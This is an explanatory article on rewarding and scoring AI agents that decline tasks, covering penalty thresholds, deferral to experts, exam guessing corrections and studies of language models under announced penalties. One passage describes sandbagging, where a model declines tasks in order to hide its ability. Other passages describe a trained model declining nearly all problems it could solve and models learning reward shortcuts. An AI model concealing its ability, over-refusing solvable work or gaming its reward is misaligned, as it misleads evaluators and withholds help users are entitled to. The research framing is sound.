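# Rewarding an Agent for Declining Tasks It Would Have Completed Correctly

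## What it means to decline a task one would have got right

Some AI systems can decline a task instead of attempting it. A language model asked for an obscure date may reply "I don't know", and a program that reads medical scans may pass a doubtful one to a doctor. Most researchers who study language models call this abstention, while older work on classifiers calls it rejection. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of rejection back to 1970. A system that declines when it is likely to be wrong makes fewer errors, and its users have more reason to trust the answers it gives. However, it will sometimes decline a task it would have got right.

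### One hundred tasks

Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks. Its chance *p* of answering correctly is 0.95 on 50 of them, 0.6 on 30, and 0.2 on the other 20. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where the error penalty λ is 3.

If the agent answers everything, then on average over many such sets it gets 47.5 + 18 + 4 = 69.5 answers right and 30.5 wrong. Its average score is 69.5 − 3 × 30.5 = −22, worse than the 0 it would get for declining all 100. If it answers only the first 50, it averages 47.5 right and 2.5 wrong, for a score of 40.

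That leaves 50 declined tasks. Each has a withheld answer, the one the agent would have given had it not declined. On average, 18 + 4 = 22 of these answers would have been right and 28 wrong.

Declining the 22 tasks the agent would have got right looks like a mistake, because the user got nothing when the agent could have produced a right answer. It also looks like a by-product of good judgement, because answering all 50 would have earned 22 points and lost 84. One could also argue that the score should ignore the 22, because a declined task has no answer to grade.

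Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge the agent's choice when it is made or in hindsight. When it decides, the agent does not know which of its answers are right. On a task with *p* = 0.6, answering is worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so declining is the better choice on all 30 such tasks. In hindsight, answering would have earned a point on 18 of them. An agent that knew more about its own errors, perhaps because it had checked its working, could have collected some of those points. So the 22 do measure a real shortfall in what the agent knew, though its decisions were right given that knowledge.

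Now suppose the agent also declines ten of the 0.95 tasks. On average, 9.5 of the withheld answers would have been right, and the score falls by 8. This decision was bad because, given what the agent knew, all ten tasks were worth answering. Yet a single declined task looks the same in both cases. Bad declining can also be extreme. In one experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small trained model declined at least 99% of held-out maths problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

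### Coverage, selective accuracy and calibration

Two standard measures for an agent that can decline tasks are coverage, the share of tasks it answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right.

| The agent answers | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 tasks | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 | 100% | 69.5% | −22 |
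| the first 80 | 65.5 | 14.5 | 4 | 80% | 81.9% | 22 |
| the first 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 22 | 50% | 95% | 40 |

Hendrickx and colleagues note a trade-off between coverage (the share of tasks an agent answers) and selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct), because an agent can raise its selective accuracy just by answering fewer tasks. Neither measure means much alone. For example, an agent that answers one easy task and declines 99 can have a selective accuracy of 100%.

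Ordinary accuracy, right answers divided by all tasks, counts every declined task as a failure, so the agent that answers everything scores higher, 69.5% to 47.5%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The paper also reports scores for four models that were at the frontier in late 2025, under a rule equivalent to the one in the example and stated in the prompt. All four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have done.

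Some measures take the withheld answer into account. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one, "combined quality", that counts a task as a success if the agent answers it correctly, or if it declines and the withheld answer was wrong. Each of the 22 is then a failure. On the 100 tasks, combined quality is 69.5 for answering everything, 81.5 for answering 80 and 75.5 for answering 50. The agent in the middle row therefore comes first, although it scores 18 points less than the cautious one under the original rule. Combined quality penalizes a wrong answer and a withheld right answer equally, so answering is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.5. Under the original rule, with an error penalty of λ = 3, answering is worthwhile only when *p* is above λ/(1+λ) = 0.75. An evaluator who switched to combined quality just to record the 22 as failures would unintentionally lower the threshold for answering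 from 0.75 to 0.5.

The survey by Wen and colleagues includes a cruder measure, the share of answerable questions that a system declines. If all 100 tasks have answers, this measure counts all 50 declined tasks against the cautious agent, including the 28 it would have got wrong.

This assumes that the agent can pick out the first 50 tasks, which requires some idea of its chances on each task. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains calibration with an analogy from the statistician Dawid: it should rain on about 60% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. A calibrated agent that states a confidence of 0.6 on the 30 middling tasks would get about 18 of them right if it answered. An overconfident agent that states 0.95 on those tasks would answer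 them too, and would finish with 22 points instead of 40.

Calibration alone is not enough. An agent that reports 0.695 on all 100 tasks is perfectly calibrated if it would get 69.5% of them right, but it can't tell which tasks are easy. Since 0.695 is below 0.75, it would decline every task, score 0 and withhold 69.5 right answers. To do better, it needs to report higher confidence on the tasks it can do than on those it can't.

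### Four reasons for declining

So far the agent has declined because it was unsure, but it can also decline for other reasons, and the reason changes what a withheld answer means. Wen and colleagues give three grounds for declining, which are that the model may lack the knowledge, the question may have no answer, or a reply may violate human values. Work on deceptive behaviour in evaluations adds a fourth, that the agent is hiding what it can do.

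The task has a right answer, but the agent may not find it. This uncertainty can come from the task, if the available information does not settle the answer, or from the agent, if the task is unlike anything in its training.

When a task has no answer, such as giving someone's unlisted birthday or solving a maths problem with a quantity missing, declining is the correct response because the model had no right answer to withhold. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes from such tasks that accuracy will never reach 100%, however capable the model. Recognising these tasks is a separate skill. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested then-current models such as GPT-4o and o1, results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions to almost no correct declining on another.

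In a policy refusal, the agent turns down a request because it judges the request harmful or forbidden, "even when it is capable of complying" (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*). Here *p* may be close to 1, but it has no bearing on whether the agent should have declined.

In cases of concealed ability, *p* may also be high, but the agent declines in order to seem less able than it is. This is a form of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a test for sandbagging from clinical psychology. On a multiple-choice task, a person who does not know the answers scores at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Declining does not produce a below-chance score, because a blank is neither right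 nor wrong.

A grader can easily confuse these. Suppose an agent declines 50 tasks, of which 22 are forbidden requests it could have carried out perfectly and 28 have no answer. The count is the same as before, 22 right answers withheld out of 50, but the agent declined none of the tasks out of uncertainty and was right to decline all 50.

An agent's stated reason for declining is limited evidence of why it declined. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the reasons the models gave for not complying. Their categories include claimed inability, the model's own rules, the wrongness of the request, and no reason at all. A claim of inability in reply to a harmful request reads just like an honest "I can't do this". The two human coders agreed perfectly on the stated reasons in a sample of 100 responses, but they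 were classifying the wording, so their agreement isn't evidence about the cause. Li and colleagues also report that models often announce a refusal and then do the task, or the reverse. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) let one refusal belong to several categories and had several people label the same response, because identifying refusals was ambiguous and noisy.

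Looking inside the model may eventually work better. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two kinds of refusal share some internal structure but separate sharply in the network's final layers. However, outside evaluators often lack access to the model's internals. A simpler remedy is to use only harmless tasks with known answers, like the 100 tasks here. Such tasks leave little occasion for policy refusals and none for the second reason, though the model could still be concealing its ability.

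### From scores and rewards to behaviour

People compute an evaluation score from an agent's responses, usually to compare it with other agents, and computing the score does not change the agent. A training reward is a number that a training program assigns to a response and uses to change the agent. The rule of 1, −3 and 0 can serve as either. The two are hard to separate in practice because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind, so a score can shape later models even if no training run uses it as a reward.

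Reinforcement learning is the usual way of turning rewards into behaviour. The model produces a response, and a fixed rule or another model grades it. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make responses with higher rewards more probable. This is repeated over a great many tasks, and nobody has to show the model a worked solution. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded a model only for correct final answers and the right format, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method depends on the reward measuring the right thing. Guo, Yang and colleagues warn that when another model does the grading, the model being trained may learn shortcuts that raise the reward without improving the work.

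Their algorithm was group-relative training, known as GRPO, which *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) presents as the leading example of the dominant approach for tasks with checkable answers. It samples several responses to the same prompt, 16 in the DeepSeek work, and compares each with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

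Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the model from changing too fast, training limits the effect of each update and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the training program samples 16 responses to one of the 0.6 tasks. Six are right, four are wrong and six decline. The rewards add up to 6 − 12 + 0 = −6, so the group mean is −0.375, and the standard deviation is about 1.58. A right answer gets an advantage of about +0.87, a wrong one −1.67 and a declined one +0.24. Declining becomes more likely because its reward of zero is above the group mean. Each right answer has a larger advantage than each declined one, but the wrong answers outweigh the right ones in total, so the model becomes less likely to answer. On a 0.95 task with 15 right answers and one declined, declining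 falls below the mean and becomes less likely. If all 16 responses decline, every reward equals the mean, and the comparison makes declining neither more nor less likely.

So far this resembles what a sensible agent would do after reading the rule. But the model may not have read the rule, and training does not adjust its behaviour on each task separately. The same parameters produce its responses to all 100 tasks, so training it to decline the hard ones can also make it more likely to decline the easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, a model trained on the rule drifts towards declining everything, even though a rational agent facing the same rule would answer exactly the tasks worth answering.

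## Setting how sure the agent must be before it answers

The threshold of 0.75 in the 100-task example follows from its payoffs. With 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining, answering is worth, on average,

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × λ = (1 + λ)*p* − λ

Declining is worth 0, so the agent should answer only if (1 + λ)*p* is greater than λ, which means

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

The quantity on the right is the answer threshold, *t*. When λ is 3, *t* is 0.75, so the agent should decline a task with *p* = 0.6. Answering would score −0.6 points on average, even though the agent is more likely to be right than wrong.

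Researchers call this Chow's rule. C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, derived it in 1957 for machines that read characters, such as the numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques, and returned to it in 1970. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both papers. Chow's machine works out how probable each character is, given the signal from the reading head. It accepts the most probable character only if that probability reaches

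(loss from misreading − loss from rejecting) / (loss from misreading − loss from reading correctly)

With losses of λ for a wrong answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a correct answer, the confidence threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Later papers often state the rule in terms of a loss for rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct prediction and *c* to a rejection, and its classifier rejects whenever its top probability is at most 1 − *c*. Here *c* corresponds to 1/(1 + λ), the chance of error above which declining is better than answering.

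Chow (1970) notes that rejection also discards "some would-be correct recognitions" and gives the rate at which this happens. Suppose an agent that follows the rule with λ = 3 raises its threshold slightly above 0.75. The tasks it newly declines all have *p* close to 0.75, so about three in four of those withheld answers would have been right. The agent gives up three right answers to avoid one wrong one, which is the ratio that λ = 3 sets. An agent that applies the rule correctly will therefore decline many borderline tasks it would have answered correctly, and a larger penalty raises the share of right answers among them.

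### Penalties and credits

An evaluator who dislikes negative scores can reward declining instead. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and declining scores *t* whether or not the withheld answer would have been right. The expected score is *p* for answering and *t* for declining, so the agent should answer when *p* > *t*. Setting *t* to λ/(1 + λ) gives the same decisions as the penalty.

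The scores under the two rules also contain the same information. Adding λ to each score under the penalty and dividing by 1 + λ turns 1, −λ and 0 into 1, 0 and *t*. In the 100-task example, the totals of −22, 22 and 40 become 69.5, 80.5 and 85, in the same order. Group-relative training produces the same advantages under both rules because it subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation.

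The evaluator should either penalize wrong answers or give credit for declining, but not both. A penalty of 3 combined with a credit of 0.75 moves the threshold to (3 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.94. Credit that depends on the withheld answer changes the threshold differently.

Under plain accuracy, the penalty for a wrong answer and the credit for declining are both zero. The threshold is then also zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. The table shows what an agent that knows its chance of getting each task right would do with the 100 tasks at several penalties.

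| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold, and equivalent flat credit | Tasks answered | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50 | 22 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 50 | 22 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 69.5 |

### Caps and floors instead of a price

Some evaluators can't easily say how much worse an error is than a rejection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) mention the case where the two are measured in different units in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. A hospital, for instance, might have to weigh a missed tumour against an hour of a radiologist's time. It could avoid this comparison by capping the error rate among answered tasks and maximising coverage within that cap, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimising errors while meeting it.

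Franc and colleagues prove that the fixed price, the cap and the floor all lead to the same kind of strategy. If an agent answers a task with *p* = 0.6 and declines one with *p* = 0.95, swapping them lowers its expected errors without changing how many tasks it answers. So the best strategy under any of these rules is to start with the tasks the agent is surest of and work down, and the rules differ only in where the agent stops.

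An error-rate cap and fixed payoffs also differ slightly in how they treat ties. Suppose the evaluator caps the error rate among answered tasks at 10%. Of the 100 tasks, the agent answers the 50 with *p* = 0.95 and expects 2.5 errors. It can then answer eight of the 30 tasks with *p* = 0.6, which brings the expected total to 5.7 errors in 58 answers, or 9.8%. A ninth would exceed the cap. Since all 30 have the same chance of success, the agent has to pick the eight at random. Fixed payoffs never require this, because a task exactly at the threshold is worth the same answered or declined.

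A cap or a floor still implies a value of λ. The agent in this example stops at *p* = 0.6, which is the threshold for λ = 1.5. A coverage floor of 60% implies the same λ, with ten of the 30 tasks answered. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equivalence for a model that can pass tasks to a second model. Under mild assumptions, any limit on the share of tasks passed on has a matching penalty for each task passed on that leads to the same best strategy. Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the coverage floor, but Chow's 1957 paper already derives the rule that makes the fewest errors for a given rejection rate.

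Under a cap or a floor, the implied penalty for a wrong answer depends on the mix of tasks, which is a serious weakness in an evaluation. Suppose someone adds 100 trivial tasks that the agent always gets right. With λ fixed at 3, the agent's decisions on the original 100 tasks stay the same. Under the 10% cap, it can now answer all 30 middling tasks and five of those with *p* = 0.2, because the extra right answers dilute the errors. A coverage floor does badly when the tasks are hard. If all 100 tasks have *p* = 0.2, a 60% floor forces the agent to answer 60 of them, at an average loss of 2.2 points each when λ is 3. A floor makes sense when there is a real limit on how many tasks the agent can decline, such as a team of reviewers who can take only 40 cases a day. Otherwise a fixed penalty is better, since the harm from a wrong answer rarely depends on how many easy questions were in the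 same set.

### When someone else takes over

So far a declined task has been worth nothing. In practice a person or a stronger model often takes it over, and then the value of declining depends on how good that fallback is. Suppose the fallback must answer, is right with probability *h*, and costs *c* points to use. Handing over is worth

*h* − λ(1 − *h*) − *c* = (1 + λ)*h* − λ − *c*

The agent should answer if (1 + λ)*p* − λ is greater than this. The λ on its own cancels, which leaves

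*p* > *h* − *c*/(1 + λ)

With *h* = 0.9, *c* = 0.4 and λ = 3, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, a little above the 0.75 that applies when there is no fallback. If the fallback is right only half the time, the threshold drops to 0.4. The agent should then answer tasks with *p* = 0.6, even though it loses 0.6 points on each on average, because handing one over would lose 1.4. As λ grows, the cost of using the fallback matters less, and the choice depends increasingly on whether the agent or the fallback is more likely to be right.

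Research on this problem is called learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) begins its account of the field with Madras and colleagues (2018) and notes that the fallback is usually a human expert whose performance is modeled explicitly. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that if there is no penalty for using the expert, a classifier should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right, which is the formula with *c* = 0. Jitkrittum and colleagues add a fixed penalty for using the second model. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) allows several experts and suggests giving each one a weight on its errors plus a fixed penalty for using it. Up to scale, a weight of 1 + λ and a fixed penalty of *c* give the formula above. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class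 Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes ordinary declining as the special case with one expert and a constant penalty.

The fallback's chance of being right usually varies from task to task, so a single threshold on the agent's own confidence may not be enough. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that such a threshold is optimal if the fallback is equally accurate on every task, but can fail badly if the fallback is a specialist. For example, with *c* = 0.4 and λ = 3 again, a fallback that is right 99% of the time on chest X-rays and 50% of the time on skin photographs gives thresholds of 0.89 and 0.4. An agent with *p* = 0.7 on both kinds of image should hand over the X-ray and keep the photograph, even though its confidence is the same for both. Random mistakes in the answer key cause a different failure. The agent is unsure on the mislabelled tasks and hands them over, but the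 fallback does no better on them, so the handover incurs *c* without making a correct answer more likely.

Mozannar and Sontag also conclude that a model of limited capacity does better if its training concentrates on the cases where the expert is weak and leaves the rest to the expert. Such a model may perform poorly when it has to answer everything, even though the model and the expert do well together. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's private records. The model then has to learn from past decisions when it helps to defer.

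### When the agent misjudges its chances

All these formulas use the true *p*, but the agent has only an estimate. Under the basic rule, a wrong decision loses an average of (1 + λ) times the distance between *p* and the threshold. With λ = 3, answering a task with *p* = 0.74 loses 0.04 points on average, while declining one with *p* = 0.95 loses 0.8. A small error in the estimate can cause a wrong decision only when *p* is close to the threshold, where the loss is small. A large penalty increases the loss at any given distance. If λ is 99 and an overconfident agent answers a task with *p* = 0.9, it loses 9 points on average.

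The agent, however, only needs to know whether its probability of being correct exceeds the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 0.8, a classifier makes the same decision whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train classifiers to predict only whether the probability exceeds the threshold, because probability estimates can be unreliable, especially from very flexible models such as neural networks. The drawback is that the evaluator has to set the penalty before training, and changing it later means training again.

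If the estimates are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, credit Fumera and colleagues with the same finding. Separate thresholds help when the estimation errors differ between kinds of task. Suppose an agent's confidence is 0.1 too high on dates and accurate on place names. With λ = 3, it should require a stated confidence of 0.85 to give a date and 0.75 to name a place. A single threshold would accept too many dates or reject too many place names.

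An evaluator can't tell from the agent's probabilities alone whether they are wrong. Chow's 1970 paper proves that, if the probabilities are correct, an evaluator can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers. In 1972, Fukunaga and Kessell tried this in simulations where the classifier had to estimate the distributions from limited samples, and the calculated error rate was far lower than the real one. The simulations used simple bell-shaped distributions of a known form, which is about the most favourable case, so there is little reason to trust this shortcut with a language model. An evaluator needs tasks with known answers to find out whether an agent that reports a 0.75 probability of being correct is right three times in four.

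Even that check covers only tasks like the ones in the test. On a task unlike its training data, a model has to extrapolate and can be confidently wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter for such tasks, which compares each input with the training data and rejects unfamiliar ones before the model makes a prediction. The filter is simple to add to an existing model, but it doesn't use the model's predictions, so it can't catch familiar-looking tasks on which the model is unsure.

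### Choosing the penalty

Better data can improve the estimates of *p* and *h*, but someone has to choose λ. Chow's 1957 paper treats the losses as "given in advance", whether they stand for dollars or for some other unit of value. Data can still inform the choice. For example, a hospital can count how often a misread scan leads to a delayed operation and measure what a second reading costs. Someone must then judge how many right readings are worth the harm of one delayed operation.

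One way to set the threshold is to ask the people who will bear the consequences how likely an answer must be to be right before they would prefer it to "I don't know". If they say 0.9, then λ is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The threshold may well differ between people and between questions, since a wrong answer in a pub quiz does almost no harm and a wrong drug dose can kill. Wrong answers to the same question can also differ in how much harm they do. Chow observed that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine, presumably because a nine, unlike an asterisk, passes for a real amount. When errors differ in this way, a threshold on *p* alone is no longer enough, and the agent has to compare the expected loss from each possible answer with the loss from declining.

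## Announcing the penalty: how people and models respond

The easiest way for an evaluator to use λ is to tell the agent its value. An agent that knows the payoffs and its own chance of being correct can work out the threshold without training. Examiners have relied on this idea since the early 1900s, so there is a long record of how people respond when they know they will lose points for a wrong answer.

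### Examinations

Psychometricians call the usual penalty on multiple-choice tests the correction for guessing, or formula scoring. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the rule as

score = right answers − wrong answers / (number of options − 1)

On a test with five options per question, each wrong answer subtracts a quarter of a point and a blank scores zero. In Frary's example, a student gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a 50-question test and leaves 13 blank, for a score of 25 − 12/4 = 22. The formula subtracts three points on the assumption that the 12 errors came from 15 blind guesses, three of which were lucky.

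In the terms used so far, λ is 1/4 and the answer threshold is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which is the chance that a blind guess among five options is right. The two match for any number of options. A blind guess is therefore worth nothing on average, and a student who can rule out even one wrong option should answer, because a guess among the other four is worth 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of a point. Budescu and Bar-Hillel conclude more generally in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that, for someone who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank. Frary notes an exception for misinformed students, since a student who has confidently ruled out the right option will lose points by guessing among the rest.

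Blanks can still make the test more accurate, because blind guesses add luck to the scores. Under this rule, a blind guess on a five-option question scores zero on average, with a standard deviation of half a point, so the total from 20 such guesses has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the old assumption that students either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible", and proposed another. Koball (1988), in *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, gives the version Lord published in 1975, which is that students leave blank only the questions on which they would otherwise have guessed completely at random. If so, formula scores are more reliable than a count of right answers, since the blanks remove luck without hiding any knowledge.

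Researchers can check this by making students answer the questions they left blank. Cross and Frary published an early test of Lord's claims, *An Empirical Test of Lord's Theoretical Results regarding Formula Scoring*, in 1977, and Koball's dissertation combined the designs of several earlier studies. Frary summarized such work in 1988 and reported that students who go back to omitted questions get more of them right than they would by chance.

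*The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999) reports a study of second- and third-year medical students at Maastricht University, who took true–false tests with a "don't know" option. The score was right answers minus wrong ones, so λ was 1 and the threshold was 0.5. The students then had to replace every "don't know" with true or false. They got about 54.5% of these answers right in one year group and 55.9% in the other, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Declining had lowered their scores by 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points on average, roughly a quarter of the spread between students. However, reliability was higher when students could decline, at 0.72 against 0.66 in one group and 0.74 against 0.66 in the other.

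So Lord's assumption was wrong, though not by much. An average of 54.5% could mean that students had a faint idea about every omitted question, or that they knew 9% of the answers outright and guessed the rest. The average alone doesn't show which is true. The second case is more worrying, because those students declined questions they should have answered with confidence.

Students leave questions blank partly because they misunderstand the rule. Frary cites surveys in which some students believed that random guessing would lower their scores, and adds that others leave blanks out of timidity. Examiners used to make this worse by telling students not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out that students who ignored this instruction were likely to outscore equally able students who obeyed it. He suggested telling students to answer whenever they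 could eliminate an option or had a hunch.

Attitudes to risk also affect how people respond. A penalty for errors and a credit for blanks can be the same rule on different scales, but *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that students will treat them alike only if they are indifferent to risk. In a field experiment with multiple-choice exams, students responded differently to the two rules, as risk aversion predicts. The number of blanks varied with gender as well as with what the students knew.

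A penalty therefore gives different scores to students who know the same amount but differ in caution. In *Scoring and Keying*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004) conclude that examiners should count only right answers. The SAT, the American university entrance test, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer until 2016, when the College Board dropped the penalty to encourage students to answer every question.

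That is a sensible choice for an exam, where the answers only measure the student. Someone who acts on a model's answers may want a threshold of 0.9, far above chance, and would be worse off if the model answered everything.

### Putting the rule in the question

In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks for language models reward guessing because, like the new SAT, they count only right answers. They propose stating the scoring rule in each question to indicate how cautious the evaluator wants the model to be.

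Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four scored below zero at 0.75, which happens only if fewer than 75% of the answers a model gives are right. So the models fell short of the accuracy the rule required, even though they had been told the rule.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) ran a larger test of stated penalties before turning to training. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They offered "I don't know" as an answer in the prompts. In four of the five conditions, they also stated the payoffs, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked the models to maximise expected reward.

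On MedQA, no model declined a question in any condition, across about 70,000 responses. The models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, even a model that gets 6% wrong loses an average of about five points per question. The models also almost never declined questions on GSM8K.

GPQA was a partial exception. GPT-4o declined 22 of the 448 questions (4.9%) without a penalty and 93 (20.8%) with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's rate of declining rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models responded to the penalty, but much too weakly. The threshold for answering at λ = 100 is 0.99, and the 11 models' accuracy on these questions ranged from 24% to 74%, so a sensible agent would have declined nearly all of them.

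The GSM8K result is weaker evidence than it looks. The models got 85% to 96% of those problems right, so they had little reason to decline at a penalty of 1 or 5. They did have reason to at a penalty of 100, but at that level mistakes in the answer key also matter. If more than one reference answer in a hundred is wrong, even a perfect solver should decline every problem unless it can tell which reference answers are wrong.

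In an example from Mohamadi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 may have been marked wrong for a correct answer. The problem asked for the total of two salaries. One person earned $40,000, 30% more than the other, and later got a 40% rise. DeepSeek-V3 called "I don't know" the safest reply but then answered 99,076.92. That equals 1.4 × (40,000 + 40,000/1.3), the correct total if the other person's salary also rose by 40%. DeepSeek-R1 probably withheld a right answer in a second example, at a penalty of 25. It declined a problem that amounts to 7 + 21 + 12 kittens because it was unsure what the word "now" meant.

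### Prompts that do change how often models decline

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got much larger effects from prompts alone. The I-CALM method asks the model to state its confidence, announces the scoring, and adds five short principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0.4, so the answer threshold is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. After each declined question, the researchers asked the model for its best guess, much as the Maastricht examiners had done with their students.

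On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects, GPT-5-mini answered 97% of the questions with a prompt that didn't mention declining. It answered 56% with the I-CALM prompt, and 29% with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Out of every 100 questions, it declined about 44 with the I-CALM prompt, including about 9 it would have got right, and 71 with the plain instruction, including about 26 it would have got right.

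Under the payoffs that Zong and colleagues announced, the plain instruction did better than I-CALM, although they regard it as causing excessive declining. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-mini would have earned about 45 points with the plain instruction and 34 with I-CALM, while declining everything would have earned 40. With I-CALM, only 64.5% of the answers it gave were right, below the 70% threshold, so on average each answer earned less than declining would have. I-CALM does better on the measure Zong and colleagues prefer, which doesn't use the announced payoffs but adds the share of errors the model withheld to the share of right answers it gave.

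The plain instruction had very different effects on other models. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%, so an evaluator can't rely on "say so if you are uncertain" to set a particular threshold. With I-CALM, Llama no longer declined almost every question. When Zong and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt, the announced payoff for declining had the largest effect. Asking the model for its confidence helped prevent indiscriminate declining, and the principles shifted declining more towards questions the model would have got wrong.

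Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option maths problems and let nine models choose one of the remaining options or decline. The prompt gave 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and told the models to decline if no option was valid. The models declined between 48% and 90% of the time. On problems that each had solved in all three attempts when the correct option was present, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 46%.

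Kim and Jung then tested six of the models with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. The size of the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the problems it had reliably solved. The wording of the instruction mattered more. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, without mentioning that there might be no valid option, GPT-5-mini's rate was 23.5% and Gemini-3.0-Flash's was 31.2%, compared with 9.1% under the fuller instruction.

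This is weak evidence that models ignore penalties. Because a right answer was worth 4 points, the three penalties put the threshold for answering at 0.11, 0.2 and 0.33. Under all three, a model should answer if it believes one of the options is right and decline if it sees that none is. The fuller instruction worked by informing the models that the options might all be wrong. Test-takers normally assume that one is correct, and a penalty alone gives them no reason to doubt it.

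### Why the results differ

The difficulty of the questions may explain some of the difference in how often models decline, but not all of it. Mohamadi and colleagues found almost no declining on two sets where most answers were right, and some on the much harder GPQA. SimpleQA and PopQA are also hard for the models that took them. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of up to 100. Most of the models were nearly always wrong on these questions, yet the rate of declining hardly changed as the penalty rose.

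The choice of models also matters, as the reactions to the plain instruction on PopQA show. But it doesn't fully explain the differences between studies either, since GPT-5-mini behaved very differently in each of the three that included it.

| Task given to GPT-5-mini | What the prompt said about declining | Share declined |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (Zong and colleagues) | nothing | 3% |
| PopQA (Zong and colleagues) | say "I don't know" if uncertain | 71% |
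| PopQA (Zong and colleagues) | earns 0.4; errors lose 1 (I-CALM) | 44% |
| Maths, right option removed (Kim and Jung) | earns 0; errors lose 1; decline if no option is valid | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Wang and colleagues) | earns 0; errors lose λ | little change as λ rises |

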